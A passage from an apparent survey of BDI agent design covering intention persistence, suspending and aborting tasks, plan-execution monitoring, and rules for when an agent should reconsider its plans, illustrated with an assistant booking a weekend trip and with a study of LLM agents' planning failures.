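Cohen and Levesque make persistence part of the definition of intention, so whether an agent has an intention today depends partly on what it will do later. Suppose two assistants have identical memories on Monday, but a bug will make one of them delete the musical on Thursday. Under their definition, only the other assistant has a persistent goal on Monday. Creel points out that an agent doesn't have to be aware of the BEFORE clause, so it can be wrong about its own commitments.

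Rao and Georgeff put persistence in the rules for revising intentions rather than in the definition of intention. The two assistants then have the same intention on Monday, and one later violates its commitment strategy. This suits a designer better, since a program can look up what it has stored but not what it will do on Thursday. The same stored intention can also be used under different strategies. Rao and Georgeff say they cover only how agents maintain intentions, and leave forming and modifying them for other work.

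A third approach derives persistence from the way events change an agent's beliefs and choices. As Creel and colleagues mention, Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin simplified Cohen and Levesque's theory into a propositional logic in 2004. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, lecture slides for a summer-school course, present a logic of this kind with a new definition of an achievement goal:

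AGoal(p) = ¬Bel(p) ∧ Choice(F Bel(p))

F means "at some point in the future". The agent doesn't yet believe p, and prefers futures in which it comes to believe p. The original definition required the agent to believe that p was false. The new definition lets the assistant have the goal of getting a ticket while it is still unsure whether its last payment went through.

The new definition also excludes goals that an agent could never recognize as achieved. Under the old definition, an agent could have the goal "p is true and I don't believe it". The agent could never believe that it had achieved this, so it would never drop the goal as achieved.

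Herzig and Lorini then assume that agents don't forget, and that an agent learns from an event only that it has happened. These assumptions let them prove that the agent either believes p or still has the goal after any event its choices allowed for. Only an event that its choices had ruled out can make it revise its goals. The logic therefore needs neither a separate definition of persistent goals nor the unspecified condition q. One drawback is that it can't represent checking the theatre's website as a single action with two possible results, so reading that the show is on and reading that it is off have to be two different events.

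They also find Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention too strong, because an agent might intend to get something done by asking someone else to do it, and too weak, because it doesn't require the agent's action to cause the result. Someone who eats breakfast just before sunrise could count as intending the sunshine. They propose that an agent intends p if p is an achievement goal and the agent believes that nobody else will bring it about. If a friend has already promised to buy the user's ticket, the assistant can still have the goal that the user gets one, but it doesn't intend this.

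### Suspending, resuming and aborting

So far, an agent can only keep a commitment or drop it, but programs that manage many tasks need more options. If the theatre's website is down until tomorrow, the assistant should set the purchase aside without forgetting it. *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008) works out when an agent may suspend a goal or plan, how it should do so and what it should do when it resumes. It also presents suspension as a general way to handle conflicts between tasks.

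When the assistant puts a task on hold, it should store what it is waiting for. When it resumes the task, it should check again that the remaining steps are possible, because circumstances may have changed. It also has to keep tracking some deadlines while the task is on hold. If free cancellation at the hotel ends on Wednesday, the assistant needs to notice this even if it has suspended the whole trip until Thursday.

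Aborting a task ends it before it has succeeded, and often leaves something to clean up. By the time the user loses interest in the musical, the assistant may have reserved a hotel room and put two seats on hold. *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) describes agents that may abort a task because of their own deliberation or, potentially, because another agent asks them to. Each plan can include an abort-method, which resembles the failure methods in some agent programming languages. For the weekend, the abort-method would release the seats, cancel the hotel and request any refunds.

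The assistant should keep its record of the trip until the clean-up is complete, because it needs the booking references. Each part of the clean-up is also a commitment with its own end. The commitment to cancel the hotel, for example, ends only when the assistant has sent the request and received a confirmation.

If other people are relying on the commitment, the assistant has to tell them too. Levesque and colleagues give the example of a driver who follows another until he knows the way home. If he recognizes the road and simply pulls over, the lead driver can't tell whether he knows the way or has broken down. In their account of joint commitment, an agent that privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible takes on a new goal of letting the other know. So an assistant that learns that the theatre has cancelled should tell the user, who may be getting ready to go, as well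 as delete its own plan.

*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) extends the scheme to maintenance goals, which aim to keep something true, such as staying within the $900 budget. Staying within the budget today doesn't end the goal, because the assistant has to do so tomorrow as well, so the goal needs an expiry date or a reason that will eventually lapse. Yorke-Smith, Harland and colleagues later combined suspending, resuming and aborting in one formal account and demonstrated it on a document workflow.

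An assistant can also lose its permission to act for a user. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper on personal assistants, distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate, which ends that authority, from shutting the agent down. A user might withdraw permission to use her card while still wanting to see the musical. Unless the mandate says otherwise, the assistant may then have no authority to cancel the hotel, so the user should decide in advance which clean-up steps it may still take.

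### What to store with a goal

The definitions suggest that an agent should store at least an achievement test, an impossibility test and a reason with each goal. Singh's effort limit and an abort-method are useful additions. For the musical, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | The user sees the musical on Saturday night |
| Achievement test | She confirms that she has seen it |
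| Impossibility test | The theatre cancels the performance, or Saturday night passes |
| Reason | She wants to see it |
| Effort limit | Two hours of searching and $200 for a ticket |
| Clean-up | Release seats, cancel the hotel, request refunds, tell her |

Each test should use evidence that the assistant can get. "The user enjoys the evening" is a poor achievement test if the assistant never asks her whether she did. An explicit impossibility test is especially important for language-model agents because they often fail to recognize that a task is impossible. This test must check whether the goal itself is impossible, not just one way of reaching it. If the theatre's own website has sold out, the assistant should try other sellers before it gives up.

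None of these tests determines what the assistant should do about the Washington concert. The user can still see the musical and still wants to, so the only possible reason to reopen the plan is the value of the alternative.

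## Watching a plan while it is carried out

The assistant can use an impossibility test to decide when to give up on the musical, but a plan can fail while its goal is still achievable. If the railway cancels the Friday train, the user can still get to New York by coach, but not by following the plan. To notice this in time, the assistant needs to know which facts the remaining steps depend on and check them between steps.

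### Working backwards from the goal

Suppose three steps remain before the user is on her way:

| Step | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | The card works; the train has free seats | The user has a ticket |
| Reach the station | The subway is running | The user is at the station |
| Board the train | The user has a ticket; the user is at the station; the train is running | The user is on the train |

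Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, gives a rule for working out what must be true at each point if the rest of the plan is to succeed. Start with the goal and move backwards. Before each step, the agent needs that step's preconditions, plus anything the later steps and the goal need that this step doesn't supply. For an n-step plan:

Kₙ₊₁ = the goal

Kᵢ = pre(aᵢ) ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ \ add(aᵢ))

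Here aᵢ is the i-th step, pre(aᵢ) is its preconditions, add(aᵢ) is what it makes true, and the backslash means "without". For the train journey, the rule gives four sets of conditions:

- **After boarding (K₄):** the user is on the train.
- **Before boarding (K₃):** she has a ticket, she is at the station, and the train is running.
- **Before going to the station (K₂):** the subway is running, she has a ticket, and the train is running.
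- **Before buying the ticket (K₁):** the card works, the train has free seats, the subway is running, and the train is running.

"The user is at the station" drops out of K₂ because the subway journey will make it true, but "the train is running" stays in every set up to boarding because no step in the plan makes it true.

This works only if no step destroys something that a later step needs. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) uses a more general version, regression, which also covers plans where a step does. It shows that the rest of a plan is valid exactly when its regressed conditions hold. Changes that don't affect those conditions don't affect whether the plan will work, so the assistant can ignore a change in the weather unless it stops the trains.

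### Triangle tables

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored these conditions in what they called a triangle table. They were working on Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes between rooms. One program, STRIPS, made its plans, and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. A simplified table for the train journey looks like this:

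| Needed for | True from the start | Supplied by buying | Supplied by reaching the station | Supplied by boarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | The card works; the train has free seats | | | |
| Reach the station | The subway is running | | | |
| Board the train | The train is running | The user has a ticket | The user is at the station | |
| The goal | | | | The user is on the train |

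Each entry amounts to a causal link from its column to its row. The conditions before a step are the entries in that step's row and every row below it, in the columns to the left of the step's own. Fikes and colleagues call this rectangle of entries a kernel. For boarding, the kernel contains the three conditions in K₃.

After every action, PLANEX looks for the latest point in the plan whose conditions, called a kernel, all hold. It tests the goal first and stops if the goal is already true. Otherwise it tests the kernel before each step, working backward from the last step, and carries out the step that follows the first true kernel it finds. If no kernel is true, it calls for a new plan.

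This lets the agent skip a step that has become unnecessary by chance. Suppose the user is already at the station for a meeting. The assistant buys her ticket, finds that the conditions for boarding now hold, and skips the subway journey. The agent also repeats failed steps by the same procedure. If the payment fails, the conditions for buying a ticket still hold, so the assistant tries again.

Fikes traces an imagined run in which a robot has to push three boxes together. The robot bumps into a box it didn't know about, records it and tries again. It then finds that two of the boxes are already touching, so it skips the step of pushing them together. When a door it meant to use turns out to be closed, no kernel is true, so it plans a detour that rejoins the original plan at the last step.

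The 1972 version is more flexible because it replaces specific objects with variables where it can. If the robot finds a locked door between the second and third rooms on its route, it may be able to reuse the first part of its plan to go through a fourth room instead. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) proposed extending the format into a general programming language for robots.

The procedure considers only the plan's final stretches, so it can miss a workable plan that skips a step in the middle. If the user is at the station without a ticket and the subway breaks down, no kernel is true, although she could still buy a ticket and board. The procedure also sets no limit on repeats, so the assistant still needs the effort limit and the record of attempted steps described earlier. Finally, PLANEX tests its conditions against the robot's stored model of the world. In the imagined run, the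 model wrongly showed the door as open, so PLANEX could not detect the error until the robot reached the door.

### Three kinds of monitoring

Lascarides, in lecture slides for a University of Edinburgh course, distinguishes action monitoring, which checks whether the next action is feasible, from plan monitoring, which checks whether the rest of the plan is feasible. Suppose the user is at home with her ticket when the railway cancels her train. An assistant that monitors only actions sees that the subway is running and sends her to the station. One that monitors the plan also checks the train and can find her a coach before she leaves. Action monitoring also misses unnecessary steps, so it would let the assistant buy her a second ticket because the purchase is feasible.

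Plan monitoring, which checks every remaining precondition before each step, takes more checks than looking only at the next step's preconditions. If a plan has ten steps, each with two preconditions that must stay true from the start, checking only the next step takes 20 checks over the whole plan, while plan monitoring takes 20 + 18 + … + 2 = 110.

Boutilier, in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, works out when a check is worth its price. In his example, a driver goes from A to B and then to C, but the road from B to C may become impassable. A perfectly reliable check at B is worth:

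probability that the road has failed × (value of the best alternative from B − value of carrying on and getting stuck)

Suppose the train has a 5% chance of being cancelled. If the user learns of the cancellation at home, her weekend is worth 150, and if she learns of it at the station, 90 (both values are invented). Checking before she leaves is then worth 0.05 × (150 − 90) = 3, which easily justifies looking at the railway's website but perhaps not waiting half an hour on the phone.

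Checking earlier isn't necessarily better. A traffic jam hours ahead may clear before the driver reaches it. The value of checking on Thursday also depends on whether the assistant will check again on Friday, and on how much better the alternatives are on Thursday.

To account for all this and for unreliable reports, Boutilier treats monitoring as a Markov decision process in which the agent can't be sure of the current state. Even three-step plans were very hard to handle with the exact methods he considered, so he solves the problem for each precondition separately and combines the answers. The agent also has to estimate how often conditions fail and what its alternatives would be worth, and an assistant will often have to guess these values.

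Neither action monitoring nor plan monitoring shows whether a plan that still works is still the best one. Fritz and McIlraith studied this question partly because of robot soccer, where the robots observe the state of play about ten times a second and must decide each time whether to replan.

One method keeps the alternatives that the planner considered when it found the best plan, including those that were impossible at the time. For each alternative, it stores a formula for its value in terms of the current state. When something unexpected happens, the agent recalculates only the formulas that mention a changed fact. It replans if an alternative is now possible and looks better than the current plan.

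In one of their examples, a shopper can go to either of two markets. Using invented numbers, suppose a round trip to the first market costs $10 and items there cost $5 each, while a round trip to the second costs $30 and items cost $4 each. For r items, the totals are 10 + 5r and 30 + 4r dollars, so the first market is cheaper for fewer than 20 items. If the order rises from 10 items to 15, the shopper can confirm the plan by putting 15 into both formulas. If it rises to 25, the second market becomes cheaper, at $130 against $135, and the shopper should replan.

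Fritz and McIlraith tested this on 2,574 simulated changes to shopping problems of this kind. On average, the method was about 209 times as fast as replanning from scratch, and it was slower in only eight cases. It confirmed that the plan was still optimal in 1,785 cases and found it invalid in 105. It triggered replanning in the other 684, although the old plan was still optimal in 340 of those. These false alarms occur because the method compares the plan with unfinished alternatives, using optimistic estimates of how good they would be once completed.

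The method needs a model of the costs and, like a policy, can't account for options missing from its model, such as the Washington concert.

### A test of language-model agents

A designer can let a language model decide when to check the state of the world, or build the checks into the software around the model. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) argues for building them in. In his design, one component checks preconditions before any tool runs, while monitors track whether circumstances still support what the agent intends.

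In an October 2026 study, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested what happens when the model decides for itself. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, each with a hidden formal model that determined which actions were possible. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, delivering packages, assigning traffic to servers and placing hospital patients in beds. Ten were unsolvable, for example because the destination city had no truck. The shortest solutions to the other 40 ranged from 2 to 63 actions.

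In the offline condition, the model received a full description and had to write a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the online condition, it acted through tools, some for observing the world and others for changing it. An impossible action ended the episode at once. The researchers tested six prompting strategies offline and three agent architectures online, with four models and 1,800 episodes in total.

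The best offline combination of model and strategy was GPT-4o asked to reason step by step before planning, which solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%). The best online combination was GPT-4o with ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and it solved 16 (40%). The larger choice of strategies offline doesn't fully explain this gap, because all four models did worse with ReAct than when simply asked for a plan. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 57.5% to 40%.

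Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that the online condition was no harder than the offline one. An online agent can use its first four calls to fetch the task overview, the objects, the available actions and the current state, which gives it all the information it would have had offline. It can then write a complete plan privately, carry it out and report that it has finished. The whole process takes five more calls than the plan has actions, and every successful offline plan would have fitted within the online limit on calls. Because only the agent changes the simulated world, a valid plan also works when it is carried out.

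The shortfall must therefore come from the agent, not the environment. "Agent" here means the model together with its architecture, which affects how the model sees the task, what it inspects and when it commits to an action.

Only 7.3% of the agents' actions followed a fresh look at the current state, although the instructions advised them to look when unsure. In 58% of the episodes in which they acted, they never looked. Impossible actions caused 84% of the failures on solvable tasks. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, hardly changed how often impossible actions caused failures. The critic saw the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the world.

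The offline planners couldn't inspect anything and still did better, so lack of inspection can't be the whole explanation. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents more likely committed to actions one at a time before they had a complete plan, relying on beliefs they rarely checked. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. One way to do so would be to make the same agents write a full plan first.

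Across the offline and online conditions, the models recognized an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). Over half of the cases recognized offline came from a single task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. The models rarely made the opposite error, mislabeling a solvable task as unsolvable only once in 1,440 episodes. Online, about nine in ten of the misses ended with an impossible action, so the agent usually failed before it could have concluded that the task was unsolvable.

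The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and deliberately left out models trained to reason at length. The two OpenAI versions date from the summer of 2024, so they were over two years old when the study appeared. By then, OpenAI had reached GPT-6 and Google had announced Gemini 4. Corrêa and colleagues found that newer models plan much better, so the 78% and 40% figures are poor estimates of what an assistant could do in late 2026.

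Newer models may still have trouble recognizing impossible tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, recognized only 27% of unsolvable block-stacking problems. But their own benchmark is small, and they ran each combination only once. It is also harsher than most booking websites, because it ends an episode after one impossible action instead of returning an error.

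They recommend that a sound validator block impossible actions before they happen, whatever the model inspects. In their environment, this would make every such mistake recoverable, though they didn't test whether the agents would recover. But a validator that checks only the next action does only action monitoring. It could stop the assistant from booking a seat on a cancelled train, but not the user from setting out for the station.

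## Deciding when to reconsider a plan

The New York plan still works despite the Washington concert. The train is running, the hotel has confirmed the room and the show is on, so an assistant that only monitors its plan will carry on. But the user might prefer the concert. To find out, the assistant would have to look for tickets, work out how much of its spending it could recover, and compare how much she would enjoy each evening. That may be worth doing for one of her favourite singers, but not for every event in the listings.

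In the 1988 architecture, the filter override picks out the events that deserve this attention and reopens only the intention that the new option conflicts with. Bratman and colleagues did not specify what should trigger it, and Cariani notes that much of the later work on BDI agents omitted it. The control loop in Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001) uses a single yes-or-no test instead. On each cycle, the agent observes the world, updates its beliefs and runs the test. If the answer is yes, it reconsiders all its intentions. Otherwise, it continues with the next step of its plan. A single test is simpler, but an override can reopen the plan for Saturday night without reopening the question of whether to go away at all.

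### A cheap test that is sometimes wrong

Like the compatibility filter, either kind of test has to take much less computation than deliberation. To be that quick, it must leave out some of what the agent would consider in deliberation, so it will sometimes give the wrong answer. Cariani points out that if every option that triggered the override went on to win in deliberation, the agent could skip deliberation and adopt whatever triggered the override. Bratman and colleagues make much the same point in a footnote.

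*Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) describes a test for when to reconsider a plan that takes little computation. It is used in a simulated robot called Milou, which collects crisps from two rooms of a food factory and takes them to a laboratory. Ten times a second, Milou's navigation program rates the current route from 0 to 1, using facts such as closed doors and narrow corridors. When the rating drops, a separate deliberation program reconsiders what to do, after a short delay that gives the navigation program time to fix the problem itself.

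On the way to room A, Milou finds the main door closed. The rating falls to 0, then rises to only 0.2 when the navigation program finds another route through a cluttered corridor. The deliberation program reopens the plan and sends Milou to room B first. When Milou comes back, the door is still closed and the rating drops again. This time there is no other room to visit first, so the deliberation program leaves the plan unchanged.

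A drop in the rating triggered both deliberations, but only one was useful. The rating also describes only the current route. Parsons and colleagues acknowledge that the deliberation program can't detect new opportunities, such as an open door that offers a shortcut. An assistant with this kind of test would reconsider its plan when the trains became unreliable, but not when the singer announced her concert.

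Parsons and colleagues call an agent optimal if it deliberates exactly when deliberation will change its intentions. By this standard, Milou's second deliberation was a mistake. But the standard ignores how long deliberation takes, and the delay can leave an agent worse off even when deliberating improves its plan.

### Rosie the repair robot

Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has several jobs to do, and the first is to fix a faulty video display. She assumes that the picture tube has burned out and brings a new one. They describe six things that could happen when she arrives:

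| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | What deliberation does, or would have done | Is deliberation worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | She turns it up instead of replacing the tube | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | She repairs it, which is slightly better | No, because she gets to her next job later |
| The old tube is repairable but will probably fail again soon | Yes | She keeps her plan | No |
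| There is a spare tube, worse than hers | No | She would have kept her plan | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them is easy | No | She would have switched | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would keep her from important work | No | She would have switched | No |

Bratman and colleagues call Rosie cautious when she reconsiders her plan and bold when she doesn't. (Cariani prefers "stubborn" to "bold", since boldness might equally suggest changing one's plans.) Caution helps her only when the problem is the contrast, and she is wrong to be bold only when the better spare tube is easy to compare with the other. If comparing the tubes would keep her from important work, she uses the inferior one, and they don't count this against her design.

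Reconsidering is worthwhile if p × g > c, where p is the probability that deliberation will change the plan, g is the average gain when it does, and c is what the agent gives up by deliberating. Rosie can't know beforehand how a particular deliberation will end, so her designer has to decide in general when she should reconsider. If picture tubes are very expensive, she should reconsider whenever she finds an alternative to replacing one, although she will waste some time on old tubes that aren't worth repairing. If one new tube is about as good as another, she should ignore spares, although she will occasionally miss a better one.

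Reducing one of these errors increases the other. Suppose 100 incompatible options come up, of which ten are worth deliberating about, and the designer can set the override's threshold at three levels (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Worthwhile options missed | Pointless deliberations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 45 |
| Medium | 3 | 18 |
| High | 6 | 4 |

If a pointless deliberation loses 1 unit and a missed option loses 2, the total losses for the low, middle and high thresholds are 47, 24 and 16, so the high threshold is best. If a missed option loses 20, the totals are 65, 78 and 124, and the low threshold is best. A more accurate test could reduce both kinds of error, but it would usually take more computation.

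### Watching the clock or the score

The simplest rule is to reconsider every k steps. Kinny and Georgeff tested versions of it in 1991, from agents that reconsidered at every step to agents that reconsidered only after finishing their current plan.

If an agent reconsiders its plan every k steps, an opportunity that lasts L steps coincides with a check with probability L/k, provided L is no greater than k. Over 100 steps, an agent with k = 10 deliberates ten times and catches 40% of the opportunities that last four steps. With k = 4 it catches all of them, but it deliberates 25 times even if nothing has happened.

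Cariani objects that an agent should reconsider a plan because the world or the agent itself has changed, not just because time has passed. An assistant that reviewed weekend plans every Monday could spend weeks deliberating when nothing had changed, then miss a concert that went on sale and sold out on a Tuesday. However, a timer has the advantage of eventually bringing up changes that nobody thought to write a test for.

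Pollack and Ringuette designed a rule for the original Tileworld, where the agent fills holes by pushing tiles into them and earns each hole's score. Their override compares the scores:

reconsider if score(rival) − score(current) > v

A higher v makes the agent bolder. They also allowed negative values, down to minus infinity, which sends every option to deliberation.

When the agent does deliberate, it can use a fuller estimate of what each hole is worth:

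value = score / (distance to the hole + 2 × the sum of the distances from the hole to the tiles)

The tile distances presumably count double because the agent has to go out to each tile and push it back. Suppose the agent is on its way to one hole when two others appear:

| Hole | Score | Distance | Tiles at | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 6 | 4 | 1 and 2 | 6 / (4 + 6) = 0.6 |
| Rival A | 9 | 10 | 2 and 3 | 9 / (10 + 10) = 0.45 |
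| Rival B | 7 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 7 / (1 + 4) = 1.4 |

With v = 2, hole A triggers the override because its score is 3 points higher than the current hole's. The agent deliberates and finds that its current hole is better. Hole B's score is only 1 point higher, so the agent never considers it, although B is worth more than twice as much as the current hole. Changing v doesn't help, because no value makes the agent consider B without also considering A. Both holes trigger the override if v is below 1, only A does if v is at least 1 but below 3, and neither does if v is 3 or more.

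Cariani mainly objects that the rule is too closely tied to one task. Even a small change to the Tileworld can make it fail. Suppose the agent has 99 points, wants to reach 100 as soon as possible, and is heading for a five-point hole when a one-point hole appears nearby. It should consider the new hole, but it wouldn't if it followed the score rule. An assistant comparing a musical with a concert has no obvious score to use.

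One could replace the score with overall desirability, D:

reconsider if D(rival) − D(current) > τ

If D is the value in the table and τ is 0.5, this rule correctly picks out B and ignores A. But the agent has to calculate both values first, which is most of deliberation. This hardly matters with three holes and all the distances given, but on a grid full of obstacles the agent has to find a path to work out each distance, and comparing two weekends takes even longer. Cariani rejects the rule mainly for this reason. He also raises the smaller problem that τ means nothing without a scale. If a designer multiplies every desirability by ten, τ must be multiplied by ten too.

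### Estimating what deliberation is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating deliberation as an action with a value of its own, so that an agent can compare thinking with acting. This is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning. Schut and Wooldridge apply it to BDI agents. At any moment, the agent has a default action, which is the next step of its plan. It should deliberate if the net value of doing so, V, is positive:

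V = U(new) − U(default) − C

U(new) is the estimated utility of the action the agent would choose after deliberating, U(default) is the estimated utility of its default action, and C is the utility lost to the time spent deliberating.

The agent can't know U(new) without deliberating, so it has to rely on past experience. Suppose the assistant has deliberated about ten clashing events before and switched three times, gaining an average of 40 units per switch. The expected benefit of deliberating about another is 0.3 × 40 = 12. If deliberating lowers utility by 5 units, V is 7 and the assistant should deliberate about the concert.

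Working out V for every possible line of thought would take too long, because lines of thought can go on indefinitely. Russell and Wefald therefore judge each piece of thinking as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. This can undervalue thoughts that are useful only in combination. For example, the assistant might keep its plan if it learned only that concert tickets are available, or only that the hotel gives refunds, but change it if it learned both. Schut and Wooldridge avoid this problem by treating the whole deliberation as one action.

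They worked out a version for a simplified Tileworld, in which the agent only has to reach a hole. It keeps to its plan if:

distance to the intended hole < average distance / new holes

"Average distance" is the average distance from the agent to every square on the grid, and "new holes" is the estimated number of holes that have appeared since the agent last deliberated. Suppose the intended hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 10. With one new hole, the right-hand side is 10, so the agent keeps going. With two, it is 5, so the agent deliberates.

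The agent estimates how many holes have appeared from how fast the world changes, without looking. If holes appear at a steady rate, the rule amounts to a timer that also depends on distance. Suppose a hole appears every five steps and the average distance stays at 10. An agent that sets out for a hole 16 steps away will deliberate after five steps, when it has 11 steps left and estimates that there is one new hole, whereas an agent that sets out for a hole 14 steps away will never deliberate on the way.

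The formula also omits the time deliberation takes, which the general model subtracts. Schut and Wooldridge report that their agent did better in simulation than agents with fixed policies, but a rule can do well without estimating utilities accurately.

Cariani criticizes a later version of the same rule, by Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons. He doubts that the two quantities are good estimates of desirability, since they leave out the holes' scores and how close the new holes are. Leaving out the scores did no harm in the 2001 experiments, where every hole had the same score. But the rule can't distinguish hole A from hole B because it uses only the number of new holes.

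His deeper objection is that an agent comparing two facts about its environment isn't metareasoning in any interesting sense, and that describing this as a comparison of higher-order utilities adds nothing. That seems right about this rule, but it isn't a reason to reject the general model. Any test an agent uses is good to the extent that it triggers when V is positive. A designer could estimate V for many cases in advance and set a simple threshold to match.

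### Cariani's rule

Cariani's own proposal looks separately at the factors that make an option desirable, which he calls determinants. The agent reconsiders if the rival is much better on any one of them:

reconsider if, for some known factor i, dᵢ(rival) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ measures how good an option is on factor i, and each factor has its own threshold, τᵢ. A factor counts as known if the agent can get a reliable estimate of it with little or no effort. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which the score is the only factor.

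In the example, a distance threshold of 2 picks out hole B, which is 3 steps closer than the current hole, but not hole A, which is 6 steps farther away.

For Saturday night, the factors might include the ticket price and how highly the user rates the performer. If she gives the singer 9 out of 10 and the musical 7, and the threshold is 1.5, the assistant should reconsider. The resale value of the theatre ticket might decide the matter, but it plays no part in the test if it takes an hour to find out. Cariani thinks this is right, because an agent that had to investigate complicated matters before deciding whether to deliberate would lose the benefit of a settled plan.

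The rule compares a new option only with the current answer to the same question. The musical and the concert are both answers to "What will the user do on Saturday night?" If the plan doesn't yet answer a question, an option that would answer it stays blocked, because Cariani expects new questions to come up during ordinary deliberation.

This could go badly wrong if the assistant misses one of the questions that an option answers. Suppose the user's flat floods on Friday and she has to let a plumber in on Saturday. If the assistant treats letting the plumber in only as an answer to "How should we deal with the flood?", the plan has no current answer to compare it with, so the option stays blocked. The assistant needs to recognize that it also answers "Where will the user be on Saturday?" A designer would have to define the questions broadly enough to catch such cases.

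An agent might not store its preferences as a list of factors. Cariani suggests that it could have a second, rough model of its preferences, similar to the programs that produce after-the-fact explanations of a neural network's behavior. The override would use the rough model, and deliberation would use the real preferences. Researchers have criticized such explanations, but an inaccurate model would do limited harm here. It could cause the agent to waste time or miss an option, but it wouldn't determine the final choice.

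### Too many factors, or too few

Cariani doesn't report any simulations of his rule, and says that comparing it with the alternatives is urgent. The three-hole example already shows one weakness. If the agent uses both thresholds, the distance threshold catches B, but the score threshold still triggers pointless deliberation about A. An option needs to pass only one test, so adding a factor can create new triggers but can't remove any.

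Suppose each factor has a probability p of being triggered by an option that isn't worth considering. If the factors are independent, the chance that at least one of n factors triggers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10%, this gives:

| Number of factors | Chance of a pointless deliberation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

To keep the chance at 10% with ten factors, the designer would have to raise the thresholds until each factor triggered only about 1% of the time. Real factors are rarely independent, and this can raise the chance further. For example, cheap hotels are often a long way from the theatre. When options involve trade-offs like this, even a bad one is likely to be much better in some respect.

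High thresholds also make the agent ignore options that are moderately better in every way. Suppose a third hole, C, has a score of 8, is 2 steps away and has both tiles at distance 1. Its value is 8 / (2 + 4), or about 1.33, more than double that of the current hole. But it is only 2 points and 2 steps better, so it exceeds neither threshold and the agent ignores it.

A designer could reduce false alarms by adding vetoes, such as ignoring any hole more than 5 steps farther away than the current one. This veto would stop the agent from deliberating about A, but also about a hole in the same place with a score of 60, which would have a value of 3.

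Cariani deals with missed options by describing the agent's preferences in more detail. In a case like the agent with 99 points, he suggests treating progress towards 100 as a separate factor. This works, but the designer has to think of it beforehand, and each new factor causes false alarms of its own. A factor can also include too much to be useful. His formal definition allows an agent to have overall desirability as its only factor, but if that were easy to calculate, the agent wouldn't need an override, and if it weren't, the factor wouldn't count as known.

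### Who sets the thresholds

Cariani mentions that thresholds could depend on the time, the situation or the agent's psychology, but he doesn't develop the idea. In the weekend example, they clearly should change with time. The hotel allows free cancellation until Wednesday, so switching to the concert on Tuesday wouldn't lose any money on the room, but switching on Thursday would lose $495. That loss reduces the gain, g, from changing the plan, so the concert should have to beat the musical by more on Thursday to be worth deliberating about.

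In people, habit serves as the threshold for reconsidering a plan. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) quotes Bratman's observation that one person may reconsider when events differ slightly from what she expected, and another only after something like an earthquake.

An artificial agent could also adjust its own thresholds. Bratman and colleagues suggest raising them if the agent spends too much time on fruitless deliberation, and lowering them if it notices too many missed opportunities. But fruitless deliberation is much easier to notice than missed opportunities. The agent knows how each of its deliberations ended, but it seldom finds out what would have happened if it had considered an option it ignored. If it learns only from what it observes, it will tend to keep raising its thresholds.

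The assistant could remedy this by deliberating about a random sample of the options its override would have ignored. Suppose 200 such options come up over a few months and it examines one in twenty. If deliberation turns out to be worthwhile for three of these ten, the assistant may be missing about 60 good opportunities and should probably lower its thresholds, though such a small sample gives only a rough estimate. A full review of the plan every few weeks, which is the every-k-steps rule with a large k, would also help as a backup. It could catch options like hole C that are a little better in every way.

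Adjusting the thresholds also takes computation, so the agent needs a policy for when to adjust them, and perhaps another for when to change that policy. Parsons and colleagues mention the possibility of a "tower of meta-controllers", in which each level controls the one below. A designer has to stop adding levels at some point. For example, the assistant could review its thresholds on the first of each month without deliberating about whether that date is a good one.

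## Experiments on how often to reconsider

How high an agent should set its thresholds depends on how fast its world changes and how long the agent takes to deliberate. Since 1990, researchers have studied this by running bold and cautious agents in simulated worlds where the experimenter controls both factors.

### The Tileworld

Most of the early experiments used the Tileworld, a grid on which an agent avoids obstacles and fills holes with tiles. The researcher sets how fast objects appear and vanish and how much the holes differ in score and difficulty. The game doesn't resemble any real job. Pollack explains in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that its designers gave up realism for tighter control over the experiments.

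Pollack and Ringuette's first experiments, in 1990, revealed little about commitment. The agent had only one kind of goal, and it earned the same score for filling a hole however it did so. Pollack later acknowledged that this left very little to deliberate about, so skipping deliberation saved the agent very little.

### Replanning after one step, four steps or a whole plan

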